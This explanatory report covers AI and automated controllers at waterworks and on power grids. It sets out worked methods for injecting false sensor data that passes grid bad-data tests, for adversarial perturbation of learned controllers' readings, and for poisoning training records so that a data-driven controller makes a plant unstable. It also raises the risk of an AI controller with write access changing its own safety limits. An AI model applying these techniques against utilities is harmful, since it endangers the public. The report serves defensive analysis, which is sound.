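An optimising controller can put more strain on the interlocks that remain, because it often saves money by using up spare margin. For example, it may pump at the lowest adequate pressure. In advanced process control, an older technique, a mathematical model adjusts the set points. Yokogawa explains that this makes the process vary less, so the plant can operate nearer its limits.

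A storage tank with a high-level trip shows what this does to an interlock. The figures are illustrative. The trip closes the inlet valve at 4.0 metres. Operators fill the tank once a night and aim to stop at 3.7 metres, but the final level varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. An AI controller aims for 3.8 metres, to store more water while electricity is cheap. If the levels follow a normal distribution, then

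trips per year = 365 × the chance that a fill goes above 4.0 metres

| Who fills the tank | Target | Standard deviation | Trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 3.7 m | 0.10 m | 0.5 |
| AI controller, no steadier than the operators | 3.8 m | 0.10 m | 8.3 |
| AI controller, twice as steady | 3.8 m | 0.05 m | 0.01 |

A controller that is steadier than the operators were can run the tank closer to its limit and still cause fewer trips. But if unfamiliar conditions make the controller only as steady as the operators were, the tank goes from one trip every two years to about one every six weeks.

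Frequent demands also make an undetected fault in the trip more dangerous. Suppose that this trip, like the one in the previous section, has 0.02 hidden faults a year, an annual test and a PFD of 0.01, and that the tank overflows whenever the trip fails to act. With operators filling the tank, there are 0.5 demands a year, so it overflows about 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. With 8.3 demands a year, almost every fault causes an overflow before the annual test can find it, so the overflow rate approaches the fault rate of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years. Multiplying 8.3 by the PFD would overstate this rate, because the next demand usually reveals a hidden fault and staff repair it.

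The lost margin also protected against sensor errors. If the controller's level sensor reads 0.2 metres low, a target of 3.7 metres fills the tank to 3.9 metres, which is still below the trip level. A target of 3.8 metres fills it to 4.0 metres, which is the trip level. Steadier control doesn't correct this error, because the controller still relies on the faulty reading.

Staff who have to reset a trip every six weeks may be tempted to bypass it, and might justify this by pointing to the controller's own high-level limit. That limit uses the control sensor, so with the trip bypassed, the tank would again rely on one sensor for both control and protection. CISA raises a related concern, that false alarms from AI could cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. AI could plausibly lead plants to bypass interlocks in this way, but there is no documented case among the deployments here.

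### Who can change the limits

A fixed limit protects the plant only while the controller cannot change it. If the AI system's account in the dosing plant can write to the PLC's whole memory, it can change the range of 0.4 to 1.0 mg/L as easily as the set point. An engineer might grant that access for a sensible reason, such as permitting a higher dose in summer. But the range would then no longer restrain a model that had learned something false, or an intruder who controlled the model.

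No deployment described here gives AI that power over a safety limit. At Google, operators define the AI's constraints, and the local control system has its own. But people can loosen limits too. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that Google would widen the AI's operating boundaries as the technology matured, to save more energy. This may be reasonable, but good performance inside the old boundaries is only limited evidence of what the system will do outside them.

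CISA's guidance predicts more devices with AI features for "engineering and modifying control" and discusses systems that actively update control logic. It also suggests that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. Anomaly detection may catch faults that a fixed threshold misses, but if it replaces the fixed threshold, the limit depends on data, and false data could move it. A plant can avoid this problem by using anomaly detection in addition to the fixed threshold.

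### When the controller outgrows the hazard study

A hazard study describes a particular plant with a particular controller. Either one can change afterwards.

Google's controller changed as training data accumulated, and its energy savings grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, according to Gamble and Gao. It also learned to take advantage of winter conditions by producing colder water than normal, which surprised the operators. This was useful and stayed within the constraints, but an engineer who had studied the system at launch might not have considered how unusually cold water would affect the equipment.

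Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI model at JSR's plant kept working without changes after staff modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The field test had by then run for almost a year with no problems observed, through outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. This is good evidence of stable operation but weaker evidence about rare faults, since a safeguard or controller that fails dangerously once in ten years would usually pass a one-year test. Yokogawa also does not report whether anyone repeated the safety checks after the modifications.

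CISA warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. This drift can be hard to notice because the model keeps issuing plausible commands. An independent trip with a fixed threshold does not drift with the model, but engineers still need to check that the threshold suits the changed process.

### How common is direct actuation?

There seem to be no figures for the share of waterworks or grid operators that let AI move equipment without approval. The closest is a count of K-water's AI plants, which Shin put at 43 in October 2025 and 이 put at 44 in June 2026. These totals do not show how many processes at each plant run without a person approving changes, or for how much of the time.

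The practice is spreading. *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026) reports that K-water agreed in October 2026 to supply its system to a plant in Hanoi, its second in Vietnam. Busan Metropolitan City plans autonomous operation at a rebuilt water plant due for completion in 2029. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that the South Korean company SK ecoplant has moved from AI that suggests settings to AI that applies them at wastewater plants and incinerators.

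In the United States, 49% of water utilities had no active policy governing AI use, according to a 2026 American Water Works Association report cited in Danahy's *Rough Water Ahead*. Some of those utilities may use no AI at all, and others may use it only for office work. There is no US figure on AI control of equipment.

On power grids, most of the AI in recent accounts advises people or processes information:

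- The Texas grid operator, in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations.
- The applications that the US research institute EPRI (2026) presented in an April webinar handle alarms, display weather and automate planning studies.
- Most AI tools in the energy sector have so far focused on forecasting, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

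CAISO, California's grid operator, was the first in the US to use generative AI to streamline its processes, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (July 2025). The system helps handle requests to take power lines and generators out of service. OATI, which supplies the software, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system is now in production and that the operator keeps final authority.

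This system does not open breakers, but its errors could still affect the grid. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* notes that all requests could technically flow straight into other systems, but that this could threaten reliability without proper validation. CAISO's staff therefore check the requests. If they began approving the AI's output without reviewing it, the grid would lose an operator's check, as can happen at a water works.

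Direct control of grid equipment is mostly at an earlier stage. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a voltage controller that researchers tested first in simulation and then with real inverters and batteries connected to a simulated grid. EM-Power Europe's *Optimizing Grid Operation* describes a European industry plan that calls for pilot projects through 2027 and large-scale use afterwards.

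Smaller sites may move sooner. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that early adopters in several industries, including power grids, are moving AI into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee also sees pressure to shorten testing and less scrutiny of new vendors. Lee runs Dragos, which has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells security monitoring for industrial plants. The article names no sites and gives no adoption figures. If Lee is right, direct AI control of grid equipment may spread first through batteries and solar farms, outside the control rooms whose AI projects are easiest to find.

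## How do false readings push a controller into an unsafe state?

A pump controller's commands depend on sensor readings, whether the controller is a fixed program or an AI system. If a reading is false, a controller that works exactly as its designers intended can still push the plant away from its target. In a simple loop, engineers can calculate how far the plant will be pushed.

### The controller corrects the reading

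Feedback compensates for most faults. If the dosing pump wears and delivers 20% less chlorine, the residual falls, the probe's reading falls with it, and the controller speeds up the pump until the reading recovers, without having to identify the fault. Feedback can't correct an error in the probe itself, because the controller has no other measurement of the residual to compare with the reading.

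Let *b* be the probe's error, so that the reading is the true value plus *b*. The integral term, the one that responds to persistent error, brings the reading to the set point, so

true value = set point − *b*

Better tuning doesn't remove this error. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 9* (2012) explains why with two quantities, S and T, that always add up to 1. S is the share of a steady disturbance that the controller leaves in place, and T is the share of a steady sensor error that it passes into the true value. A controller that removes 80% of a disturbance therefore also passes on 80% of a sensor error. With integral action, it removes the whole disturbance and passes on the whole sensor error.

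Designers usually compromise by making the loop respond strongly to slow changes and weakly to fast ones, since sensor noise is mostly fast. This helps with electrical noise, but not with dirt that builds up over weeks or an intruder who shifts a reading slowly.

None of this depends on how the controller calculates its commands. A model trained to keep the probe's reading near 1.0 mg/L will learn to do that, whatever the water contains. A model that also receives the flow and the dose might detect that the reading is inconsistent with them, but a fixed program could make the same comparison. Learned controllers also have weaknesses of their own, but false readings can cause this failure without them.

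### A chlorine probe that reads low

Suppose the dosing plant treats 10,000 cubic metres of water a day, its chlorine target is 1.0 mg/L, and the water consumes no chlorine. One milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre, so the plant needs 10 kg of chlorine a day.

If dirt on the probe makes it show only 60% of the true value, the controller raises the dose until the reading is 1.0 mg/L again. The water then contains 1.0 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 mg/L of chlorine, and the pump uses 16.7 kg a day. The reading still rises when the chlorine does, so the loop settles and the error is limited.

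A frozen reading removes that limit. If the reading sticks at 0.8 mg/L, the controller calculates an error of 0.2 mg/L that never shrinks, however much chlorine it adds. The integral term keeps adding up this error and raising the dose until the pump reaches its maximum. If that maximum is 60 kg a day, the water ends up with 60,000 g ÷ 10,000 m³ = 6 mg/L, compared with 3.5 mg/L if it is 35 kg a day.

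How long this takes depends on the tuning. If an error of 0.2 mg/L makes the integral term each hour raise the dose by 2 kg a day, the larger pump goes from 10 kg a day to its maximum in 25 hours, and the smaller one in 12.5 hours. The accumulated sum then keeps growing unless the program limits it, and the pump may keep running too fast for a while after someone repairs the probe.

| Condition of the probe | Reading on the screen (mg/L) | Chlorine in the water (mg/L) |
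|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reads 0.3 mg/L low | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Shows 60% of the true value | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Frozen at 0.8, 35 kg pump | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Frozen at 0.8, 60 kg pump | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Frozen at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0, because the controller stops the pump |

The last row is dangerous in a different way because customers receive water without any disinfectant. In the second and third rows, the screen shows exactly the reading operators want to see.

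The pump's size is a physical limit that no false reading can change, but a pump needs spare capacity because water consumes chlorine. On a day when the water consumes 2.5 mg/L, the plant has to add 3.5 mg/L to leave 1.0 mg/L, which takes all of the smaller pump's 35 kg. The protection also depends on the flow. If the plant treats only 5,000 cubic metres a day, the same pump can add 7 mg/L.

### The US limit is an annual average

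The US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4.0 mg/L, according to *Comprehensive Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rules (Stage 1 and Stage 2)* (2016), a quick reference guide from the Environmental Protection Agency. The larger pump can therefore raise the chlorine above that concentration, but the smaller one can't at full flow.

A day at 6 mg/L would not by itself break the rule, however. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), a utility averages its samples each month, and every quarter it averages the past year's monthly figures. The Arizona Department of Environmental Quality's web page *Stage 1 Disinfection Byproducts Rule*, revised in December 2024, still uses this running annual average. A utility whose average exceeds the limit must notify the regulator and the public.

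If the samples showed 6 mg/L for a whole quarter and 1.0 mg/L for the other three, the annual average would be (6 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 mg/L, well within the limit. The rule therefore can't serve as an alarm for a runaway pump. Operators who want to stop one within hours have to choose their own threshold and time limit.

### Why the loop looks normal

An operator cannot tell from the dose and the reading alone whether the probe is reading low or the water has become dirtier. At 16.7 kg a day, clean water should contain 1.67 mg/L of chlorine, but the screen shows 1.0. The probe could be wrong, or organic matter in the water could have used up the other 0.67 mg/L. The operator needs another measurement to tell the two apart, such as a hand test of the treated water.

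An intruder who falsifies sensor data can cause a plant's own controller or staff to do the harm. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, call this indirect manipulation, as opposed to direct manipulation, in which the intruder sends harmful commands or changes the controller's program. In their example, falsely low pressure readings make a pipeline's controller raise the real pressure beyond safe levels. Such commands look normal because they come from the real controller. A mechanical relief valve with no network connection would still limit the damage.

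Accidental errors can also have large effects. In Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024), the security consultant Joe Weiss describes a Florida power plant where one faulty voltage sensor gave a steam turbine's controller false data. The controller made the plant's output swing by 200 megawatts, and power flows as far away as New England swung by 50 megawatts. Weiss also describes a large factory where engineers checked the raw sensor signals and found more than half of the sensors out of calibration or not working. The factory's supervisory system had not flagged the problem. Weiss doesn't name the factory, and one site is little evidence of how common this is. But the finding is consistent with the arithmetic, since a control loop with a biased probe shows a reading that is on target while the true value is off.

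### How a grid control centre checks its readings

A grid control centre is better placed than the dosing plant because it has more measurements than it strictly needs. State estimation uses the surplus to check them against one another. In its simplest form, the model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, and *x* is the list of *n* state variables, the unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition. The matrix *H* gives the readings that each condition would produce, and it depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The meters' errors are *e*, which is unrelated to the control error in the dosing loop.

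This is the "DC" model, a linear approximation of an alternating-current grid. Its state variables are voltage angles, which measure how far the voltage wave at each point is ahead of or behind the wave at a reference point. Power flows along a line from the end with the larger angle to the end with the smaller one.

The software looks for the estimate *x̂* that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then calculates the residuals, *z* − *Hx̂*, the differences between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. It divides each residual by its meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. If the meters have only ordinary random errors, this sum follows a known pattern, the chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. The control centre can therefore set a threshold that good data exceed only, for example, 1% of the time, and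 treat any higher sum as a sign of bad data.

### False readings that pass the test

The test checks whether the readings are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011; a longer version of a 2009 conference paper) proves that an intruder can therefore pass the test with false readings that are consistent with each other.

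Suppose the intruder adds a list of errors *a* to the readings, and chooses it so that *a* = *Hc* for some list *c*. The false readings are then *z* + *Hc*, which is what the meters would show if the grid's condition had changed by *c*. The best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residuals become

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The residuals are the same as before the attack, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. Because *c* can be any list of numbers, the intruder can make the error in the estimate as large as they like. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold that rejects the false readings also rejects the original ones.

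A network of three points, or buses, shows how this works. A line connects each pair, and all three lines have the same reactance, the property that limits how much power flows for a given difference in angle. With suitable units, the flows are

P12 = *x*₁ − *x*₂, P23 = *x*₂ − *x*₃, P13 = *x*₁ − *x*₃

Adding the first two gives the third, so the flows must satisfy P12 + P23 = P13. Bus 3 is the reference, with an angle of zero, so the three readings depend on two unknown angles. Suppose each meter has a typical error of 0.02. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is then about 6.6. The table leaves out random errors to keep the numbers simple.

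| Readings | P12 | P23 | P13 | P12 + P23 − P13 | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 added to P12 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 33, alarm |
| 0.2 added to P12 and P13 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0, no alarm |

With the error in P12 alone, no set of angles fits the readings. The best fit leaves a residual of about 0.067 on every meter, so the control centre can detect an error but can't tell which meter it came from. With the same error in both P12 and P13, the readings perfectly fit a possible state of the grid, but one in which the angle at bus 1 is 0.2 higher than it really is.

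A small error in a single meter can also go undetected; in this network, any error below about 0.09 stays under the threshold. Liu and colleagues show that an intruder can do more damage by combining small errors with the consistent kind.

### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

The results of state estimation go to the people and programs that schedule generators and check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. State estimation doesn't open breakers itself, but a false estimate can mislead those people and programs just as a false reading misleads the chlorine controller.

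Suppose the line from bus 1 to bus 3 can safely carry 0.7, and an intruder makes both P12 and P13 read 0.2 too low. A scheduling program that loads the line up to its limit will stop when the reading is 0.7, when the true flow is 0.9. A relay with its own instruments might disconnect the line, which would protect the equipment but shift the flow onto other lines.

Automatic generation control is more directly exposed because it adjusts generators without waiting for a person. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) studies an intruder who aims to corrupt this control while passing the bad-data test. Frequency and power can plausibly change only so fast, so the intruder has to shift the readings gradually. That gives defenders some time, but slow changes are also the ones a control loop tracks most closely. Each turbine's governor senses its own shaft speed, so it should resist part of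 the error.

Liu and colleagues point out that experienced operators may spot something odd even when the software does not. A utility would lose that chance if it let an AI system act on the estimate without their approval.

### What an intruder must know and reach

In the original attack, the intruder must know *H*, and therefore how the grid is connected at that moment. Maintenance and breakdowns often change the connections, and Liu and colleagues note that normally only the power company's control centres have this information. The intruder must also alter every reading for which *a* is not zero, either at the meter or on its way to the estimator. Many of the meters are in protected substations.

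In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an intruder could in most cases put a chosen error into one state variable by compromising only 10 specific meters. An intruder who can reach more than *m* − *n* meters can always find some undetectable error, wherever the meters are. Any two meters are enough in the three-bus network, where *m* − *n* is 1, but the intruder would need more than 800 in the 300-bus grid to be sure of finding one.

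Extra measurements make the attack harder. If the control centre in the three-bus system also metered the total power leaving bus 1, that meter would read 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, while the false flows in the table's last row add up to 1.4. The intruder would have to alter a third reading to hide the mismatch.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that false readings can evade detection even when the control centre uses the full alternating-current equations instead of the DC model. The test measures only how far the readings are from obeying those equations, so any false readings that obey them closely enough will pass. Liu and colleagues expected their attack to have less effect on large grids, where the DC model is inaccurate, but this finding makes that expectation less reassuring.

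Xiao and Weng also weaken the assumption about *H*. They built consistent false readings from past measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations, without the particular grid's details, and tried them on simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. An intruder would still need access to those records and to the live readings. But keeping the grid's layout secret is not enough, and a utility should also guard its archive of measurements. Cary and Cebul recommend the same for industrial plants, where an intruder could use the archive to train a model that produces false readings.

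### Which measurements to protect

A utility can close the blind spot in the DC model only by protecting enough meters to determine the grid's condition without the others. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of these "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to detect the attacks. A measurement is protected if an intruder can't change it at the meter or on its way to the control centre.

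In the three-bus network, protecting any two meters is enough to expose a false reading from the third. If P12 and P13 are certain to be right, they determine both unknown angles, and a false P23 will be inconsistent with them. Protecting only one meter isn't enough. If that meter is P12, an intruder can add 0.2 to both P13 and P23, and the flows will still balance.

A full defence therefore needs at least as many protected measurements as there are state variables, or around 300 in the 300-bus grid. A utility may be able to replace some of them by measuring state variables independently. It can also defend only the most important part of the grid. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) treats choosing which meters to protect as finding the shortest route that links selected points on a map, and gives a fast method that does almost as well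 as the exact one.

Haider and colleagues propose a defence that repeatedly changes the labels telling the control centre which reading came from which meter, without altering the meters themselves. An intruder's matched errors are then applied to the wrong meters and are no longer consistent with each other. In tests on simulated grids, fewer than 3% of attacks went undetected. The method relies partly on a secret shared between the control centre and the equipment that collects the data. If the secret leaks while only a few labels are changing, more attacks can go undetected than with no relabelling.

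### When half the sensors may be false

Detecting a false reading is easier than working out the true value, but a controller that has to keep running needs the true value. Any method can tolerate only a limited number of sensors giving false readings.

Suppose four probes measure the same chlorine residual, and two show 1.0 mg/L while the other two show 1.67 mg/L. If up to two probes may be false, either pair could be right, and there is no way to tell which from the readings alone. With five probes and at most two false ones, at least three must agree on the true value.

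*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) extends this reasoning to plants whose sensors measure different things and are read over time. Two possible conditions of the plant can be told apart only by the sensors whose readings would at some point differ between them. If there are 2*q* or fewer such sensors, an intruder who controls *q* sensors could falsify half of them in one condition, or the other half in the other condition, and produce identical data. Recovering the true condition therefore requires more than 2*q* such sensors for every pair of conditions. That number can't exceed the total number of sensors, so recovery is impossible once half or more of the plant's sensors may give false readings.

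Almost all systems of the type studied can correct as many false sensors as this limit allows, which is one out of three or four, two out of five, and four out of ten. Particular plants may correct fewer. In the three-bus network, a change in the angle at bus 1 alters only two readings, P12 and P13. Correcting one false meter would require it to alter more than two, so the control centre can't correct even one from a single set of readings. This is why the mismatch in the earlier example didn't show which meter was wrong.

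The result rests on several assumptions:

- The defender has an exact, linear model of how the plant behaves.
- The sensors have no random errors apart from the attack.
- The intruder controls a fixed set of sensors, which the defender can't identify in advance.
- The false readings can have any size, and the plant can start in any condition.

Real plants are noisier and less predictable than this, which makes recovery harder. But defenders often know something that rules out a false reading, such as that a tank can't fill in a second. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge could narrow the possibilities, but don't pursue it. They assume the set of attacked sensors is fixed because taking over a new sensor usually takes much longer than one round of estimation. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes a fixed set and a known maximum number of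 false sensors. A utility would have to justify that maximum from the way its network is built, because it can't be determined from the readings.

The method that tolerates the most false sensors can also be too slow to use in a large system, because it searches for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the data. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster calculation that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of false sensors, but it requires stricter conditions to work.

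A more capable controller is subject to the same limit. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if any controller can stabilise a plant despite false sensor readings, the plant's true condition can also be recovered from the same data. The proof doesn't cover every nonlinear plant, but a learned controller would still face the ambiguity with the four probes, because it can't distinguish a safe dose from an overdose when its inputs are identical in both cases.

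The limit applies when every sensor is equally suspect. If engineers know that an intruder can't reach one probe, that probe can provide the correct reading even when all the others are false. The system has to give that reading priority, though, because a majority vote would discard it.

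## What new weaknesses do learned controllers bring?

Engineers can calculate in advance how far a false reading will push a conventional control loop from its target. A learned controller's response depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, so a slightly wrong reading can have an effect that nobody predicted. An intruder can also corrupt the records the controller learns from.

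### How a small error changes a decision

A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn readings into actions. Many learned policies estimate the total reward that will follow each possible action, called its Q-value, and take the action with the highest value. If a voltage controller scores "raise the voltage one step" at 5.02 and "do nothing" at 5.00, any error that lowers the first score by more than 0.02 relative to the second reverses the decision. The designer of an ordinary thermostat chooses its switching point, but a learned policy with a hundred inputs can have many switching points that nobody has mapped.

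Small errors in many readings can also add up. Suppose the difference between the two scores depends on 100 readings and changes by 0.05 per unit change in any of them. If every reading is wrong by 0.02 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the difference typically shifts by √100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01. If an intruder chooses the directions so that every error shifts the difference the same way, the total shift is 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1, which is ten times as much and easily enough to reverse the decision.

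To state the problem formally, let *s* be the list of true readings, *π* the policy and *η* the list of errors that the intruder adds. The controller's action is

*a* = *π*(*s* + *η*), where no error in *η* is larger than *δ*

The policy acts on the false readings, but the plant's response depends on its true condition *s*. At each step, the intruder picks *η* to minimize the total reward. The loss is the total reward with true readings minus the total reward with false ones. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

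A wrong action also changes the conditions for the next decision. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that errors therefore compound over time, unlike errors in image classification. It dates the first demonstrations of such attacks on learned policies to 2017.

### Tests on simulated power grids

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested a learned voltage controller in PowerGym, a simulator of local power networks. The network had 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller set inverters, capacitors, batteries and transformer taps to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. A simulated intruder knew the controller's whole policy and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal.

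Chung and Zhang compared two attacks. One calculates the most harmful direction for each error in a single step, and the other refines the errors over twenty steps. They then retrained the controller with twenty-step attacks mixed into its training data, a method called adversarial training. The table gives results over 50 simulated days. Rewards are negative because they count penalties, and a violation is a bus voltage outside the 5% limit in one hourly step.

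| Readings | Reward, ordinary training | Violations, ordinary training | Reward, adversarial training | Violations, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −7.11 | 650 | −6.73 | Not reported |
| One-step attack | −23.34 | 3,000 | −9.16 | 0 |
| Twenty-step attack | −19.96 | 5,437 | −8.49 | 0 |

The twenty-step attack caused more than eight times as many violations as occurred with true readings. Its errors were also smaller. Only 44% of its false readings reached the 10% maximum, compared with 92% of the one-step attack's.

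These errors were still large. A conventional regulator would also respond wrongly to a reading that is 10% too low, raising the true voltage to 10% above nominal, twice the permitted deviation. Chung and Zhang did not run a conventional controller on the same false readings, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from using a learned controller. The baseline was also weak, since it broke the voltage limits 650 times when every reading was true.

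Adversarial training worked well against attacks of the same size as those in training, but a controller trained only on one-step attacks still had 257 violations under the twenty-step attack.

In Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, the learned controller relieves overloaded lines by changing how a 14-bus grid connects. The tests ran in Grid2Op, a grid simulator, for 35 episodes of up to 28 simulated days each. They compared three sources of false readings:

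- Random faults, such as missing or inaccurate measurements, that lasted half an hour on average.
- Errors of up to 10%, calculated at every step to make the controller's best action look worse.
- A second learned model, trained to choose when and how to interfere.

In most tests with the first two, the controller kept more than 90% of its normal reward and ran for more than 90% of its normal time before the grid failed. With the learned attacker, both figures fell below 30%, although the attacker changed only about 53 of every 1,000 actions. Random faults at the highest rate changed about 34 and did far less damage, which suggests that the timing and choice of the false readings mattered more than their number.

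The learned attacker had an advantage, though, because it could replace a few readings with zero or a very large number as well as make errors within the 10% bound. Tjhay and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two, so the collapse is not clear evidence that small errors alone are enough to cause one. A simple range check might have caught the extreme values.

### From simulators to working plants

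Neither experiment ran the false readings through a control centre's bad-data test. Tjhay and colleagues chose the 10% bound because earlier researchers had reported that state estimation could not detect errors up to that size. But detection also depends on whether the readings agree with one another, as the three-bus network showed. An intruder would therefore have fewer errors to choose from, because they would have to both fool the policy and fit a possible state of the grid.

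Keeping the model secret gives only partial protection. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) describes an attack in which the attacker doesn't know the controller's parameters, but observes its inputs and tests how it responds to them. A utility could make this harder by limiting who can query the model and recording every query. An intruder on the network might still learn something from the controller's normal inputs and commands.

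Tjhay and colleagues designed their system to advise a human dispatcher, who could reject a strange recommendation. Their simulation, however, measured what happens if every recommendation takes effect, which is closer to letting the system control equipment directly.

Some newer controllers estimate how unfamiliar their situation is. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, describes one that hands control to a conventional optimisation program when this estimate is too high. This should help in a heatwave unlike any in the training data. Zhang acknowledges that deliberately false readings can lie close to normal data, which makes them harder to recognise. Switching to the conventional program also doesn't correct false readings if it uses the same measurements.

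Buyers should also check which false data a controller is designed to withstand. The controller in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Vu and Doan, 2026) is built to withstand false data that enter between the controller and the actuator. Its guarantee rests on the assumption that the controller measures the plant's condition correctly, so it doesn't cover false sensor readings.

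The evidence for water is less direct. *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (Homaei, González Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a model that predicts water demand for a Spanish supply network. The attacks had a stronger effect when they adjusted their errors as they went along. A bad forecast could make a utility pump too much or too little, but the model controls no equipment.

*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained to dose chlorine in a simulated network with 17 chlorine sensors, two flow meters and five injection points. The training goals cover chlorine limits, cost, evenness across the network and steady dosing, but not resistance to false readings. The simulation also includes contamination that no sensor measures directly, so the controller has to respond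 to it using its usual readings. Organic matter uses up chlorine, so a controller that learns to add more whenever the level drops suddenly could do the same after a false low reading.

Real waterworks are also messier than simulators. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of machine-learning predictions at a working drinking-water plant, describes its data as noisy and often incomplete. A change in chemical dosing could affect the pressure on a filter within 30 minutes and the filter's efficiency over months. Noise can hide small errors that an intruder adds to sensor data, but it can also disrupt a carefully calculated attack. Slow processes give staff more time to notice a problem if they have another measurement to check against.

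### Poisoned records can produce an unstable controller

Training-data poisoning can corrupt a controller even when all the live sensors are correct. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, study an attack on controllers designed without a mathematical model of the plant. Engineers vary the plant's inputs, record its responses, and calculate the controller directly from the record. An intruder changes the recorded responses before that calculation.

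A chlorinated storage tank gives a simple version with one measured quantity. Let *x* be the difference between the chlorine level and its target of 1.0 mg/L, and *u* a change in the dose. Half of any difference washes out each hour, so the true tank follows

next *x* = 0.5*x* + *u*

The intruder leaves the record of doses alone but rewrites the chlorine readings to fit a different tank:

next *x* = −1.5*x* + *u*

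The coefficient has moved by −2. Digge and colleagues call this shift *δ*, which is unrelated to the error bound used earlier. The table compares the two records during a test in which engineers raise and lower the dose.

| Hour | Change in dose (mg/L) | True reading (mg/L) | Poisoned reading (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
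| 4 | +0.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| 8 | – | 0.96 | −0.14 |

The engineers now choose a rule of the form *u* = *Kx* to bring the chlorine back to its target. For the false tank, each hour's difference from the target is (−1.5 + *K*) times the last, so *K* = 1.5 looks ideal because it removes the whole difference in one hour. In the real tank, the multiplier is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the controller adds chlorine when there is already too much, and the difference doubles every hour.

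Choosing another value of *K* doesn't help. The false tank is stable only if *K* lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and any such value gives the real tank a multiplier between 1 and 3. The intruder therefore needs to know only that the controller will stabilise the plant in the record, not how the engineers will design it.

In the example, the intruder used the tank's true equation to write the false record. Digge and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. Their method starts from the true first reading and builds the rest of the false record one step at a time:

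1. Take the difference between the false and true readings so far, and work out how the real plant would carry it into the next step. If the test varied the inputs enough, a suitable combination of recorded responses gives the answer without a model.
2. Add *δ* times the current false reading.
3. Add the result to the next true reading, write it into the record, and repeat.

The altered record fits a mathematically possible plant, so checking whether each reading follows from the last doesn't reveal the change. In a plant with several measured quantities, the method shifts all the growth factors by the same amount, *δ*. A controller keeps a plant stable only if it makes every factor smaller than 1 in size. If *δ* is at least 2 in size, any controller that does this for the false plant leaves every factor of the real one larger than 1 in size. A smaller shift can still make the real plant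 unstable but doesn't guarantee it.

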